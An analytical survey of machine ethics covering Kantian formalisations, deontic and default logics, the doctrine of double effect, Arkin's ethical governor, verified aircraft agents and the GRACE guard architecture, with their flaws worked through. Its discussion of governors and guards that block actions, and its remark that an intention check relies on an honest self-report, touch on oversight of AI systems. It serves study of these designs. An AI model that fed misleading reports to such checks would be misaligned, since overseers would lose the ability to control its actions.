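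The Andersons' position changed alongside the work on public opinion. They had held that machines should not make life-and-death decisions on their own, because ethicists disagree about such decisions. In the interview, Susan Leigh Anderson makes an exception for driverless cars. She expects them to kill fewer people than tired or distracted human drivers, and thinks the public might accept them if it had a say in what they do when a death is unavoidable. She would adopt the majority's view, probably society by society, and let people revise it as they revise laws.

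She considers this consistent with leaving life-and-death decisions to humans, because humans would give the cars their rules. That is fair, but her position gives up much of the original project. The standard is now what most people will accept instead of what ethicists agree on. And under the strict distinction she drew in 2005, a car that only follows rules people have chosen for it belongs to computer ethics.

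The Andersons' views on method have changed less. Michael Anderson argues that deep learning is of little use here because it needs large amounts of data, and there are few agreed ethical cases to learn from. He thinks people will have to do the hard work of deciding how they want machines to treat them. Companies that make robots for older people have not waited for that work to be done. One such robot, ElliQ, is a companion for isolated people who live alone. Berlinger et al. (2026) explain that robots of this kind run on large language models, which are products of deep learning.

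## Kantian machines that test the reason for an action

Kant's universal-law test doesn't seem to need the Andersons' lists of duties or the ethicists' answers that their programs learn from. It applies to a maxim, which is the rule a person acts on, including the reason for acting. Olson (2026), in *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, compares a surgeon who cuts into a willing patient to save her life with a job candidate who stabs a rival to death. Both cut someone, and a machine whose only rule was to do no harm would need an exception for surgery. Kant's test can tell the two cases apart by their purposes.

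### The test as a procedure

A program could carry out the test in four steps:

1. State the maxim in the form "I will do this action for this purpose".
2. Suppose that everyone who has the purpose does the action.
3. Look for a contradiction between that supposition and acting on the maxim oneself.
4. If there is a contradiction, label the action, done for that purpose, forbidden. If there is none, label it permissible. If leaving the action undone would be forbidden, label it obligatory.

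Philosophers disagree about what counts as a contradiction. On the logical reading, a maxim fails if the action would be inconceivable once everyone did it, as with promising in a world where all promises were false. This reading doesn't rule out killing, which stays conceivable however many people do it. Singh (2022), in *Automated Kantian Ethics*, gives the example of a mother who kills her crying children to get some sleep. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard prefers a practical reading, on which a maxim fails if the action would no longer achieve its purpose if everyone did it. The mother's maxim fails because, if all mothers acted on it, her own mother might have killed her as a baby. Both Singh and Olson use the practical reading. It correctly rejects the mother's maxim, but the reason is strange because it doesn't take the children's deaths into account.

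Olson works through the false promise in detail. Karli wants money to travel, and she considers promising Jan to repay a loan that she doesn't intend to repay. Supposing that everyone acts on her maxim gives this universal law:

∀x (x wills to have travel money → ∃y x makes a false promise to y)

In words, everyone who wills to have travel money makes a false promise to somebody. The program also needs three background facts: someone other than Karli wants travel money, a promise gets the money only if the lender believes it, and lenders believe promises only if nobody makes false ones.

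The law and the first fact imply that somebody makes a false promise. Lenders then believe no promises (the third fact), so promising is no longer a way to get money (the second fact). But when Karli acts on her maxim, she takes her promise to be a way to get money. This contradiction makes the promise forbidden, even though none of the three facts mentions right or wrong.

However, the third fact is too strong. It implies that a single false promise destroys everyone's trust, so Karli's own promise already defeats itself, and the proof doesn't need the supposition that everyone does the same. If anybody in this world makes a false promise, the same facts also imply that an honest promise made to get travel money is forbidden, because lenders wouldn't believe that one either. Olson acknowledges that promising survives occasional breaches and plans to add ways to express "few" and "most" to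 the logic.

The proof about helping others has a different problem, which is the purpose it attaches to helping. Karli's maxim is never to help anyone, so as to have time for leisure. Everyone wants leisure, so if everyone acted on this maxim, nobody would help anybody. People need some help to stay alive, as infants or when they are ill, and Karli has to be alive to will anything. Her maxim is therefore forbidden, and she must sometimes help someone. But Olson defines obligation by reversing the action and keeping the purpose. Read literally, the theorem obliges Karli to help someone in order to have leisure time. This is odd because the logic is meant to make machines do the right thing for the right reasons.

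### What Powers thought a machine would need

The Kantian proposal at the 2005 symposium was *Deontological Machine Ethics* (Powers, 2005), in which the philosopher Thomas Powers suggested that a machine could sort actions into forbidden, permissible and obligatory by testing their maxims for consistency. He also saw that this test alone might be vacuous, forbidding only maxims that are obviously contradictory. Karli's maxim is not obviously contradictory, so a machine with no information about lenders would find no contradiction in it and would label the false promise permissible. Such a machine would permit more actions when it had less information, which is the opposite of what safety requires. Powers proposed to strengthen the test with subsidiary maxims and "buttressing" rules.

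*Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (Powers, 2006) considers three views of how the test works. On the first, the machine deduces what to do from the facts. The second adds commonsense reasoning, in which a conclusion usually holds but can be withdrawn in light of new information. Logicians call this non-monotonic reasoning, and Dyoub and colleagues name default logic, which handles rules with exceptions, as a suitable form of it. Unlike Olson's third fact, a default rule that people trust promises would let a program keep its conclusion about lenders after learning of one cheat, but withdraw it when supposing that everyone cheats.

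The third view treats ethical deliberation as a search for coherence, much as people revise their beliefs to fit together. A new maxim has to fit the maxims the machine already holds, so the result depends heavily on which ones it accepted first. Suppose a care robot considers two maxims, to answer patients' questions truthfully and to keep relatives' secrets. If it has already accepted the first, it will reject the second as soon as a patient asks about a secret, and if it accepted them in the opposite order, it will reject the first. It could revise its earlier choice, but coherence gives it no reason to give up one maxim rather than the other. Coherence also doesn't make the starting maxims good, since a robot that began with ruthless ones could reject every maxim of kindness for failing to fit.

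Powers still thought the project promising. Manna and Nath (2021), in *Kantian Moral Agency and the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, quote his reasons: rules are mostly easy to compute with, and a machine that has concluded what it ought to do will do it, whereas people can be weak-willed. They object that such a machine would act only in conformity with duty, not from duty. Powers set a lower standard, writing in the reprint, *Prospects for a Kantian Machine* (2011), that a simulacrum of ethical deliberation would be no disgrace, since many humans may do no better.

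### Maxims that are too narrow

Singh discusses a well-known way to cheat the test. Suppose John Doe's maxim is to lie for quick money whenever his name is John Doe. If everyone acted on it, only people called John Doe would lie, lenders would hardly notice, and the lie would still work. The maxim passes, although the lie is the same as it would be without the name. To reject the maxim because a person's name is morally irrelevant, a machine would need to know which circumstances are relevant, and Singh's system has no rule for this.

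An innocent maxim can also fail if it is stated with the wrong circumstance. Some critics of Kant say that a man who marries a man fails the test, because if all men did so there would be no more children. Kantians answer that his maxim is to marry the person he loves, which everyone can act on. The answer is convincing, but it depends on knowing why people marry.

Hooker and Kim require a maxim, which they call an action plan, to be as general as possible while still describing the agent's real reasoning. In their example, an ambulance driver who is late for an appointment with his boss uses the siren to get through heavy traffic. If ambulance drivers did this only when late for their bosses, it would be too rare to prompt a crackdown, so the narrow plan passes. But the driver would also use the siren if he were late to collect his children. His real plan is to use it whenever being on time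 is really important, and that plan fails because the city would start checking if all drivers followed it.

This catches people who describe their reasons too narrowly, but not a driver who really would misuse the siren only for his boss. A machine could easily be like that driver, since it may have no reasons beyond the rule in its code. Hooker and Kim avoid this problem by treating the programmer as the agent, so the question becomes why anyone would write so narrow a rule.

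Olson leaves circumstances out of maxims and replaces every named individual with a variable, so John Doe becomes "any person" and his trick fails. Maxims still describe the action and its purpose, though, and Olson concedes that murder might pass if someone described it as destroying a collection of cells. Leaving out circumstances is also a problem because people often have good reason to act differently in different circumstances. Olson agrees that context matters and hopes to find a safe way to put it back.

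Wright (2018), in *Rightful Machines*, avoids maxims by turning from Kant's ethics to his theory of justice. Legal duties concern outward behaviour, so someone who performs a contract has met the obligation whether they acted out of honour or fear of a lawsuit. Wright therefore thinks that builders should aim for machines that respect enforceable rights, and programs the duties in a form of logic programming that allows exceptions. Such duties are easier to specify, but a machine that follows them no longer tests the reason for an action.

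### Hooker and Kim's generalisation principle

Hooker and Kim start from the idea that if certain reasons justify an action for one person, they justify it for anyone who has the same reasons. They write an action plan as C(a) ⇒ A(a), meaning that agent a takes the conditions C as sufficient reason to do A. The plan is generalisable only if

◇P( C(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x (C(x) ⇒ A(x)) )

P means "it is physically possible that" and ◇ means "the agent can rationally believe that". The agent must therefore be able to rationally believe that it is physically possible to have these reasons and do this action in a world where everyone with the same reasons does it too.

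Their example is a shopper who steals a watch from an open display for two reasons: he would like a new watch, and he can get away with it. Many other customers have the same reasons. If they all stole, the shop would put the watches under glass and install a security system, and the second reason would no longer be true. The thief can't rationally believe otherwise, so the theft is unethical. Like Olson's proof, this argument depends on a prediction, here about how shopkeepers react to theft.

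Hooker and Kim add two principles. The first is that an agent must not adopt a plan that interferes with other people's ethical plans. The second is that, among the plans that pass this test and the earlier one, the agent should choose one that it can rationally believe will produce the most utility.

Hooker and Kim apply this to the Andersons' dilemma about a patient who refuses a medicine that would only make the patient more comfortable. The Andersons, following experts, say the machine should respect the patient's autonomy and not notify the overseer. Hooker and Kim reply that notifying doesn't stop the patient from doing anything, and that any preference the patient has for the overseer not to know is not a plan. They assume that notifying also does slightly more good, so their utilitarian principle favours it.

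In a variant of the case, a patient who refuses medicine loses some privileges. Notifying then interferes with the patient's plans to use those privileges, so it is wrong unless the patient gave informed consent on entering the institution. The patient must have understood the consequences and had a realistic alternative to agreeing. Taking consent into account is an improvement on the Andersons' eldercare robot, which has no input for what a patient has agreed to.

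The verdict on the original case is less secure because it depends on how one describes the patient's plan, which raises the problem of describing maxims again. Hooker and Kim consider a plan not to tell the overseer personally, and the machine doesn't interfere with that plan. If the plan is instead to keep the overseer from finding out, the machine does interfere.

Hooker and Kim also object that the Andersons cannot protect one person against a crowd. Suppose a company gives false evidence to send an innocent manager to prison, and 10,000 people profit from it. They say the Andersons would have to score the violation of her autonomy at −10,001 to prevent this. That would be true of a system that adds up scores, but the learned clauses don't do this. The first clause of MedEthEx protects a fully autonomous refusal however large the benefit of overriding it.

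The generalisation principle refers to agents rather than specifically to humans. Hooker (2018), in *Truly Autonomous Machines Are Ethical*, concludes that people should not lie to a robot merely because it is convenient, provided the robot can give reasons for its actions. Hooker's example is a housework robot that leaves the dishes and explains that its joints are rusting and its mechanic told it to avoid water. On this view, a reminder robot would owe nothing to an automatic pill dispenser, which has no reasons to give. Kim, Hooker and Thomas Donaldson later offered their principles as a solution to the alignment problem. McDonald (2022), in *AI, alignment, and the categorical imperative*, reports that they define this as the problem of giving AI systems moral intelligence.

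### Singh's proofs in Isabelle

Hooker and Kim leave the reasoning to the programmer. Singh automated it using Isabelle, a program that constructs and checks logical proofs. Singh took an existing Isabelle library for deontic logic and added about 100 lines, including Kant's rule as an axiom. A maxim in this system consists of circumstances C, an act A and a goal G. The rule forbids any maxim that would not be effective if everyone acted on it.

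One demonstration distinguishes lies from jokes. Critics of Kant say that his ban on lying would also cover untrue stories told for fun. Korsgaard answers that a lie, unlike a joke, works only if someone believes it. Singh based the definitions of lying and joking on this difference and assumed that if everyone utters a certain falsehood, nobody believes it. Isabelle then proved that lying is forbidden and joking is permissible.

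The other demonstration uses a famous objection to Kant, in which a murderer comes to the door and asks whether his intended victim is at home. Korsgaard argues that one may lie to him because he is hiding his purpose and is therefore a liar himself. Isabelle proved that the lie is permissible. According to a comment in the code, the proof doesn't use the commonsense assumptions taken from Korsgaard, so the program reached her conclusion without using her argument.

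Singh also wrote eight tests of faithfulness to Kant, which check, for example, that obligations never contradict one another and that the system can forbid natural acts such as killing. Singh's version passed all eight, as expected, because Singh used the tests to guide the programming. A version based on a 1976 formalisation by Moshe Kroy passed two, and the deontic logic without any Kantian axiom passed none.

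While programming, Singh found that the rule leads to inconsistency if it applies to maxims like "When I eat breakfast, I will eat breakfast to eat breakfast." Singh therefore restricted it to well-formed maxims, whose circumstances don't already contain the act or the goal, and presents this as a small philosophical discovery made by computer. But the formal definition requires much more than that. It says that in every possible world

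¬(C → G) ∧ ¬(C → A)

The statement C → A is false only where the circumstances hold and the agent doesn't do the act. A well-formed maxim is therefore one whose circumstances hold in every world, while the agent never does the act and never achieves the goal. Since there is then no world in which everyone acts on the maxim, the claim that it would be ineffective if everyone did is true by default, just as it is true that all of a childless person's children are doctors. So the rule forbids every well-formed maxim, including honest ones.

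The definition forbids joking too. Since no maxim can be both forbidden and permissible, Isabelle could prove that joking is permissible only because the assumptions of that proof contradict one another, and anything follows from a contradiction. The repair looks simple. The definition should require only that the circumstances hold without the act in some world, not in every world. But someone would have to redo the proofs, and some might fail. None of the eight tests could have revealed the fault, because none checks that an innocent action comes out as permissible. Isabelle guarantees that conclusions follow from the definitions, but a person has to check that the definitions mean what their author intended.

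### Using people merely as means

Kant's other well-known formula forbids treating anyone merely as a means. Bentzen and Lindner (2018), in *A Formalization of Kant's Second Formulation of the Categorical Imperative*, implemented this rule as a Python program in the HERA software library. The user enters the possible actions, their consequences, what causes what, and the goals of each action. The user also marks whether each event affects each person positively or negatively.

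The program treats a person as an end if some goal of the action affects them positively and none affects them negatively. It has two definitions of treating someone as a means. On the narrow one, the person is affected by something that helps to bring about the goal. On the broad one, it is enough that they are affected by the action or by anything that happens because of it. An action is permissible if everyone treated as a means is also treated as an end. Bentzen and Lindner apply this to several cases:

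| Case | Result |
|---|---|
| Bob kills himself to escape pain | Forbidden: his death is the goal, and he gets nothing from it |
| Bob has his leg amputated to survive | Permitted: he benefits from the goal |
| Bob gives Alice flowers because her delight will please Celia | Forbidden, unless Alice's happiness is also a goal |
| Bob borrows $100 from Alice and means never to repay it | Forbidden |
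| Bob diverts a runaway tram from five people to one | Permitted on the narrow definition, forbidden on the broad one |
| Bob lets Alice drown | Permitted |

The flowers example shows how demanding the formula is. Everyone gains and a utilitarian would not object, but the formula forbids the gift because Bob uses Alice to please Celia. Bentzen and Lindner accept that a taxi passenger must likewise have the driver's earnings among their goals. A person may find it hard to adopt such a goal, but a machine only needs one more entry in a list. Adding Alice's happiness to the robot's goals changes the verdict on the flowers, even if the robot acts exactly as before.

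A second rule deals with the drowning by requiring the agent to choose, from the permitted actions, one whose goals benefit the most people. Bob must then rescue Alice. The program could not handle Kant's example of a man who wastes his talents, because being lazy and becoming an artist both benefit him, and the program cannot represent what is wrong with laziness.

A more serious gap is that the program doesn't represent consent. If a robot forced an antibiotic on the man who refuses it for religious reasons, the treatment would affect him negatively, but its goal, his survival, would affect him positively. The program would therefore count him as an end as well as a means and permit the treatment, just as it permits the amputation. The rule about benefiting the most people would even prefer treating him to doing nothing. As Wright explains, Kant thought that one uses a person as a mere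 means by acting in a way the person "cannot possibly agree" to. A lender can't agree to a deception, because it works only if she doesn't know about it. But the program's model of the false promise contains no promise, and the program forbids the loan because Alice loses her money.

### Whether machine ethics can do without intuitions

Hooker and Kim turned to Kant because they distrust the expert intuitions that the Andersons' systems rely on. They say that an intuition is not an argument, and that experiments show irrelevant features of a situation can change people's moral judgements. They see no evidence that ethicists do better, though they admit in a footnote that the review they cite compares ethicists' beliefs with their behaviour and doesn't test their intuitions directly. They also say that engineers build driverless cars largely to remove human error, so it would be strange to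 train the cars on unreliable human judgements. The Andersons' method also gives no answer where experts disagree.

The Andersons reply that people who have thought long and deeply about ethics acquire expertise in it. Ross went further and called the convictions of thoughtful, well-educated people the data of ethics, comparable to sense perceptions in natural science. The comparison is useful because perceptions can also be wrong. Scientists correct mistaken perceptions by comparing observations and looking for explanations that fit most of them, and they would have nothing to explain if they discarded all observations.

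The Kantian systems support Ross on this point, because Olson and Singh rely on intuitions too. Olson calls Karli's false promise "intuitively impermissible" and chose the practical reading of Kant partly because it forbids murder without extra assumptions. Singh says that the eight tests come partly from moral intuition. The conviction that killing one's children for a night's sleep is wrong gave both a reason to reject the logical reading.

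Hooker and Kim could answer that using a few convictions that nearly everyone shares to choose a principle is different from training a machine on dozens of disputed verdicts about medicine. This seems right, and it is a good argument for using fewer and firmer cases, but the result still depends on human judgement. Although Hooker and Kim say that their method needs people only for matters of fact, these include identifying each agent's real plan, which determines the verdict in the case of the refused medicine.

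They make the stronger argument about cases where experts disagree. The Andersons would keep machines out of such cases, but a machine that is already involved often can't abstain. For example, while the robot waits for someone else to decide whether to notify the overseer, the overseer remains uninformed.

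## Checking actions against explicit rules

A designer who has decided what a robot should do, whether by Kant's test or by learning from experts, still has to make the robot do it. A common design uses two components. The first, which may be a route planner, a neural network or an ordinary controller, proposes actions without checking whether they are ethical. The second compares each proposal with written norms and permits it, blocks it or ranks it against the alternatives. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (Dennis, Fisher and Winfield, 2015) calls the second component a governor and describes the idea as well understood. Vanderelst and Winfield's Ethical Layer is one example.

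The checker can be far simpler than the component it checks. A checker that compares three plans under four norms has so few cases that a computer can test them all, whereas nobody can list everything a route planner might suggest. However, a proof that the checker compares plans correctly doesn't show that the norms are good or that the plan descriptions it receives are true.

### Obligation and permission in logic

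Deontic logic adds an operator O to ordinary logic, so that Oφ means "it is obligatory that φ". An action is forbidden if not doing it is obligatory (O¬φ), and permitted if it isn't forbidden (¬O¬φ, or Pφ for short). *Logic-Parametric Neuro-Symbolic NLI* (Farjami, Redondi and Valentino, 2026) uses a standard system called KD, which has the axiom Oφ → Pφ, meaning that whatever is obligatory is also permitted.

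Suppose a hospital robot ought to deliver a medicine, and ought to record the dose if it delivers the medicine. With d for delivering and r for recording, these norms are O(d) and O(d → r). O(r) follows in KD, so the robot ought to record the dose, and by the axiom it is also permitted to. A sensible third norm is that if the robot doesn't deliver the medicine, it ought not to record a dose. If the lift breaks down and the robot doesn't deliver, this norm gives O(¬r), which contradicts O(r). The program could then prove anything, including that every action is permitted.

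Logicians call the third norm a contrary-to-duty obligation, because it applies only after something has gone wrong. One remedy is a conditional operator, O(ψ/φ), read as "ψ is obligatory given φ". Given a ranking of possible situations from best to worst, O(ψ/φ) is true if ψ holds in the best situations where φ is true. Among situations without a delivery, the best are those without a false record, so the robot ought not to record the dose.

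### Robots that must prove an action permissible

In *Toward a General Logicist Methodology for Engineering Ethically Correct Robots*, Bringsjord, Arkoudas and Bello (2006) proposed that a robot should take only permissible actions and perform every relevant action that is obligatory for it, subject to ties and conflicts. Each meaningful action would have a proof that it is at least permissible. They preferred proof to testing because a robot can pass every test and still fail in the next case.

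The proofs draw on three sets of formulas. The first is a translation of an ethical code that people have chosen. The second describes concepts with no ethical content, such as time, events and agents. The third describes the robot's surroundings, such as the floor plan of its hospital. Bringsjord and his co-authors don't favour any ethical theory, and the robot's human overseers could combine theories, using a utilitarian code for doses of painkillers and a deontological one for mercy killing. If the logic can't settle a question, the overseers reason about it with an interactive prover, so the proofs use steps that people can follow, such as assuming the opposite of a claim and deriving a contradiction.

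Their example, which Dyoub and colleagues summarise, has two robots in an intensive care unit. One looks after a patient on life support and could switch it off to obtain organs for five other people. The other looks after a patient who needs very expensive pain medication and could delay it to save the hospital money. The researchers formalised several ethical codes and queried each with a theorem prover called Athena. The codes range from a harsh utilitarian one, which leads to both actions, to a benevolent one, which leads to neither.

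This lets a hospital see what a code implies before a robot follows it. But the hospital has to choose between the codes on other grounds, because the proof that a robot should switch off the life support under the harsh code is as valid as the proof that it should not under the benevolent one.

Missing information can also keep the robot from acting. If its floor plan leaves out a new ward, the robot may be unable to prove that entering the ward is permissible, and will stay outside. This is safer than Powers's consistency test, which permits more when the machine has less information. In intensive care, though, a patient can also die because the robot did nothing, and the second condition helps only if the robot has enough information to derive the obligation to act. Nallur (2020), in the survey *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, adds that even simple contradictions between rules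 and situations made it hard to guarantee behaviour.

### Rules with exceptions

Most ethical rules tolerate exceptions, so they call for non-monotonic reasoning. Dyoub and colleagues recommend answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a rule can depend on the absence of information. A rule for a care robot might be:

accept ← refuses, not confused

The robot accepts a patient's refusal unless the program can derive that the patient is confused. If a nurse enters that the patient has a high fever and is confused, the program no longer concludes that the robot should accept the refusal. A second rule, `try_again ← refuses, confused`, then applies without any change to the first.

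The program outputs one or more answer sets, each a collection of conclusions that the rules jointly support. Conflicting norms can produce more than one. Suppose a relative's secret comes up in conversation, and one rule has the robot keep the secret unless it tells, while another has it tell unless it keeps the secret. The program then produces two answer sets, one for keeping the secret and one for telling. Programmers can eliminate answer sets with a constraint, which is a rule with nothing to the left of the arrow. The constraint "← keep, danger" excludes any answer set in which the robot keeps the secret while someone is in danger, so in that case only telling remains.

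Researchers have applied this method to Aristotle's rules, Kant's test and the objection about lying to a murderer. *Action Languages Based Actual Causality for Computational Ethics* (2022) also uses it to implement a definition of when an event counts as the actual cause of an outcome.

The word "not" in the first rule has moral consequences. If nobody has examined the patient, the program cannot derive that the patient is confused, so the robot accepts the refusal. If the designer had written "accept ← refuses, competent" instead, the robot would keep trying until somebody had established that the patient was competent. The solver handles both versions correctly but cannot determine which is better, so the designer must decide whether an unexamined patient should risk being neglected or being pressured.

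### The doctrine of double effect

Many actions have both good and bad effects, and a rule that forbids all harm would forbid most surgery. The doctrine of double effect, which comes from Catholic theology, sets out when such an action is permissible. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, state it as five conditions:

1. The action is not forbidden in itself.
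2. Its good effects outweigh its bad ones by more than a set amount, γ.
3. The agent intends a good effect and doesn't intend any bad one.
4. The bad effects are not a means to the good ones.
5. If there are bad effects, the agent would rather not have been in the situation.

They formalised the first four in a logic with operators for knowledge, belief, intention and obligation. They left out the fifth because it requires hard reasoning about what the agent would prefer if things were different.

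They then ran two standard cases in which a runaway trolley is heading for two people who can't get out of the way. In the first, the agent can switch the trolley to a side track, where it will kill a third person. In the second, there is no switch, but the agent can push the third person in front of the trolley, which will stop it and kill him. A utilitarian calculation that counts only deaths treats the cases alike, but most people think it is acceptable to switch the trolley and not to push the person.

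The program gives each death a value of −1 and sets γ at 0.5. The results are:

| Condition | Switching | Pushing |
|---|---|---|
| Not forbidden in itself | Met | Met |
| Net good above 0.5 | Met: 2 − 1 = 1 | Met: 2 − 1 = 1 |
| Only good effects intended | Met | Met |
| Harm not a means | Met | Not met |

To test the fourth condition, the program deletes every statement that mentions anyone or anything involved in the bad effect, then checks whether the good effect still follows. With the third person deleted, switching the trolley still saves the two people, so the program classifies his death as a side effect. In the pushing case, the two people are no longer saved once he is deleted, so his death is classified as a means. These results match the usual verdicts, and the check takes less than half a second in each case.

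The deletion test can misclassify a side effect as a means. Suppose a nurse gives a child a painful injection that cures an infection. The pain does nothing to cure the child, but if the program deletes every statement about the child, the cure disappears too. The program would then treat the pain as a means and forbid the injection. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord call the definition "far from perfect" and acknowledge that it stops being intuitive when the two effects involve the same objects.

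The third condition requires access to the agent's intentions. The researchers imagine two driving systems that each have to hit either a person or a dog, and both hit the dog. One of them has learned to like killing dogs and intends to do so, so it violates the doctrine, but nobody could tell the two apart from their choices in this situation. A system could report its intentions in words, but then the check would depend on the report being honest. In the trolley cases, the program derives the intention to save the two people from a duty to save them, which the researchers supplied along with the values. The logic cannot yet represent uncertainty, so it can't handle a trolley that might stop by itself.

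### HERA and the house that would not evacuate

HERA, the library in which Bentzen and Lindner implemented Kant's second formula, has a different test for means. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (2020) describes HERA as combining several principles, including consequentialist calculation and double effect. For each consequence of an action, the user writes a mechanism that specifies when that consequence occurs. One event causes another if both occur and the second would not have occurred without the first. The program checks this by switching off the first event, leaving the other mechanisms in place and recalculating.

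HERA's test gives the right answer about the injection, since the child still recovers if the program switches off the pain. Its answer about the push depends on which event the user marks as bad. Suppose the user writes that the trolley stops if it strikes the man, and that he dies if it strikes him. If the user attaches the value −1 to his death, the trolley still stops when the program switches the death off, so the death is not a means and the push is permissible. If the user attaches the −1 to the collision instead, the push is forbidden. Philosophers have long argued over whether someone who pushes the man could claim to intend only the collision, and a HERA user takes a side in that argument by choosing which event gets the negative value.

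The same kind of choice caused a failure that Dennis and Fisher (2024), in *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, found in their own version of the system, called Juno. They modelled a smart home with a fire at night. The house can turn on the lights and attempt an evacuation, with these mechanisms:

- lights_on := turn_lights_on
- people_can_see := lights_on ∨ daylight
- people_leave := evacuation_attempt ∧ people_can_see
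- people_safe := people_leave ∨ ¬danger

Having the lights on has a value of −1, because it uses electricity, and people being safe has a value of 10. Turning on the lights and evacuating the house therefore scores 9, but the program ruled it out. The doctrine's fourth condition forbids using a bad effect as a means to a good one, and people could not leave without the lights. The house therefore had to let everyone stay in the fire.

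Dennis and Fisher use this case to argue that approval of a system's values by the people affected does not make the system correct. Every line of the model looks reasonable, and many people would have approved it. The developers could not agree on how to fix it. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating electricity use as a separate effect of the lights being on, so that it no longer lies on the path to safety.

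That repair would not be enough for the simplified model they print, because their version of the doctrine also requires at least one intended consequence with a positive value. The model lists two intended consequences, the lights being on and people leaving, but gives neither a positive value. Only being safe has one, and it isn't listed as intended. If the unlisted values are zero, the house would not evacuate people even at noon. A user could fix this by adding one line, but would first have to notice that it was missing.

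### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin's group at Georgia Tech designed the best-known governor for armed military robots and demonstrated a prototype in simulation. The name comes from James Watt's governor, which kept steam engines within safe limits. Arkin's governor sits between the controller that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. When the controller proposes lethal force, one part of the governor converts sensor readings and mission information into logical statements, and another compares these with two kinds of constraint.

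Prohibitions come mainly from the laws of war. The robot stores these in long-term memory, and changing them requires two-key permission. Obligations come from the rules of engagement for a particular mission. The governor allows force only if no prohibition applies and at least one obligation requires it. It then searches for the option with the least expected collateral damage, and blocks even that option if the damage would be too great for the military importance of the target. When it blocks an action, it reports the constraint responsible so that the planner or a human commander can find an alternative.

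Missing information affects the two kinds of constraint in opposite ways. If the governor has no evidence that an obligation applies, the robot doesn't fire. But a prohibition applies only if the governor has the facts that trigger it. The prototype's prohibition protecting cultural landmarks, for example, requires a statement that the target is near one. If the landmark isn't on the robot's map and the robot's sensors don't recognise it, the governor can apply every rule correctly and still allow the attack.

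The design also assumes that robots will eventually be able to identify targets accurately in war, and people must set the required level of certainty before each mission. Nallur argues that no known governor could judge whether harm is proportional to a military aim. Arkin's governor does make what is called a proportionality calculation, but someone has to enter how important the target is, which is a large part of the judgement.

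### An aircraft with no good options

A governor that only blocks actions is useless to an aircraft running out of fuel, because the aircraft must land and landing at any of the sites may break some rule. In *Ethical Choice in Unforeseen Circumstances*, Dennis, Fisher and colleagues therefore designed an agent for an unmanned civilian aircraft that may break an ethical rule when its other options are worse. The agent normally uses plans that follow the Rules of the Air. If none applies, or the one it tries fails, it requests new plans from a separate planner. The planner labels each plan with the ethical concerns it might violate, and the agent ranks the plans by a fixed policy.

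In one scenario the aircraft is low on fuel and cannot find a safe landing site. The planner offers three plans, and a higher number marks a more serious concern:

| Plan | Concerns it might violate |
|---|---|
| Field under power lines | Critical infrastructure (4), objects on the ground (3), low-flying rule (2), own aircraft (1) |
| Field with people in it | People (5), low-flying rule (2) |
| Empty public road | Critical infrastructure (4), low-flying rule (2) |

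The agent compares the most serious concerns first, so the field with people in it is the worst plan. The other two plans are equal at 4, but the field under power lines also has a concern at 3, so the agent lands on the road. The policy ignores how likely or how bad a violation would be. A tiny risk of touching one person therefore counts as worse than the certain destruction of a power station.

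The researchers then used model checking, in which a program explores every state that another program can reach and tests whether a stated property always holds. They applied it to only one of their three scenarios. In that scenario, another aircraft approaches head-on, and the required right turn hasn't worked. The planner offers three more plans: turn left, which breaks the rule about turning right; return to base, which risks hitting an aircraft; and make an emergency landing, which risks hitting an aircraft, hitting something on the ground and breaking the low-flying rule. The model checker let the approaching aircraft appear or disappear at any moment, so that any plan might succeed or fail.

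Four properties were verified, one for each concern. A property holds if, whenever the agent chooses a plan that violates the concern, every plan it hasn't tried violates that concern or one from a list of equally or more serious ones. Each check took 21 to 25 seconds and covered 54 states.

These properties guarantee that the agent tries turning left first, but they don't guarantee that its next choice is the right one. Returning to base and landing both risk hitting an aircraft, so an agent that preferred the landing, with its two extra risks, would pass all four checks. The actual agent correctly returns to base. Dennis and colleagues say that further properties of this kind could establish that the agent always makes the most ethical choice.

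Even proving a complete set of properties would not show that the policy itself is right. In another scenario, the aircraft's brakes fail on the runway. It can turn left into the runway lights, turn right towards a member of staff, or continue towards a manned aircraft. In the paper's text, hitting the manned aircraft is the most serious concern, and the agent turns left. But the printed code lists the four ranks in reverse order, with the manned aircraft at 1, and the published selection rule would then send the aircraft straight on. This is presumably an error in the printed listing, and it did no harm, but a proof that the agent follows its policy would be just as valid for the reversed policy.

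*Formal verification of ethical choices in autonomous systems* (Dennis, Fisher and colleagues, 2016), the journal version of the work, states that the agent chooses the most ethical available plan "to the best of its beliefs". Those beliefs include the planner's labels. In the first prototype, the researchers wrote the planners by hand for each scenario, so the labels were correct by construction. A real planner's labels could be wrong, for example if it labels a road as empty just before a car comes round the bend.

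Dennis and Fisher later distinguished two kinds of property that a designer can check, one of which is whether the program applies its rules correctly. To check this for a robot that follows Asimov's laws, their team gave its governor two or three tasks to choose from and tried every combination of verdicts about which task was better under each law. They verified that the robot broke the third law only when every alternative broke the first or second. A similar check on Vanderelst and Winfield's formula would probably have exposed the cases in which it ranks obedience above human safety.

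The other kind concerns whether the rules are the right ones, and designers can check this only against particular situations in which they already know what should happen. The aircraft team allowed any combination of four landing sites to be available and confirmed that the aircraft would land on a road only if there was no empty field. The smart home failed a check of this kind, which required it to always try to evacuate the house during a fire. The method depends on someone thinking of the situation, and Nallur objects that model checking assumes a context the designers have foreseen.

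### GRACE and rules that people add later

*Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, published in January 2026, starts from the assumption that nobody can write a complete set of rules in advance. The GRACE proposal also objects to training a single system both to do its job and to behave well, because nobody can then inspect, dispute or correct its moral reasoning separately. It divides the agent into three modules:

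- The Moral Module reasons from explicit rules about which types of action are permissible.
- The Decision-Making Module contains the original agent, which may be a language model, and chooses the most useful action within those limits.
- The Guard checks the chosen action and blocks it if it doesn't belong to a permitted type.

A Moral Advisor outside the system, such as a human overseer or a committee, can object to what the agent did. When objecting, the advisor must state what type of action the agent should have taken and why.

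Each rule is a default under which a type of fact favours a type of action, and some rules have priority over others. In the worked example, a hypothetical therapy assistant has one rule to protect private information and another, with higher priority, to follow the patient's stated wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and intend to harm themselves. The patient's location is private and the patient has made no request, so only the privacy rule applies. The assistant can't alert anyone without revealing the location, so it does nothing.

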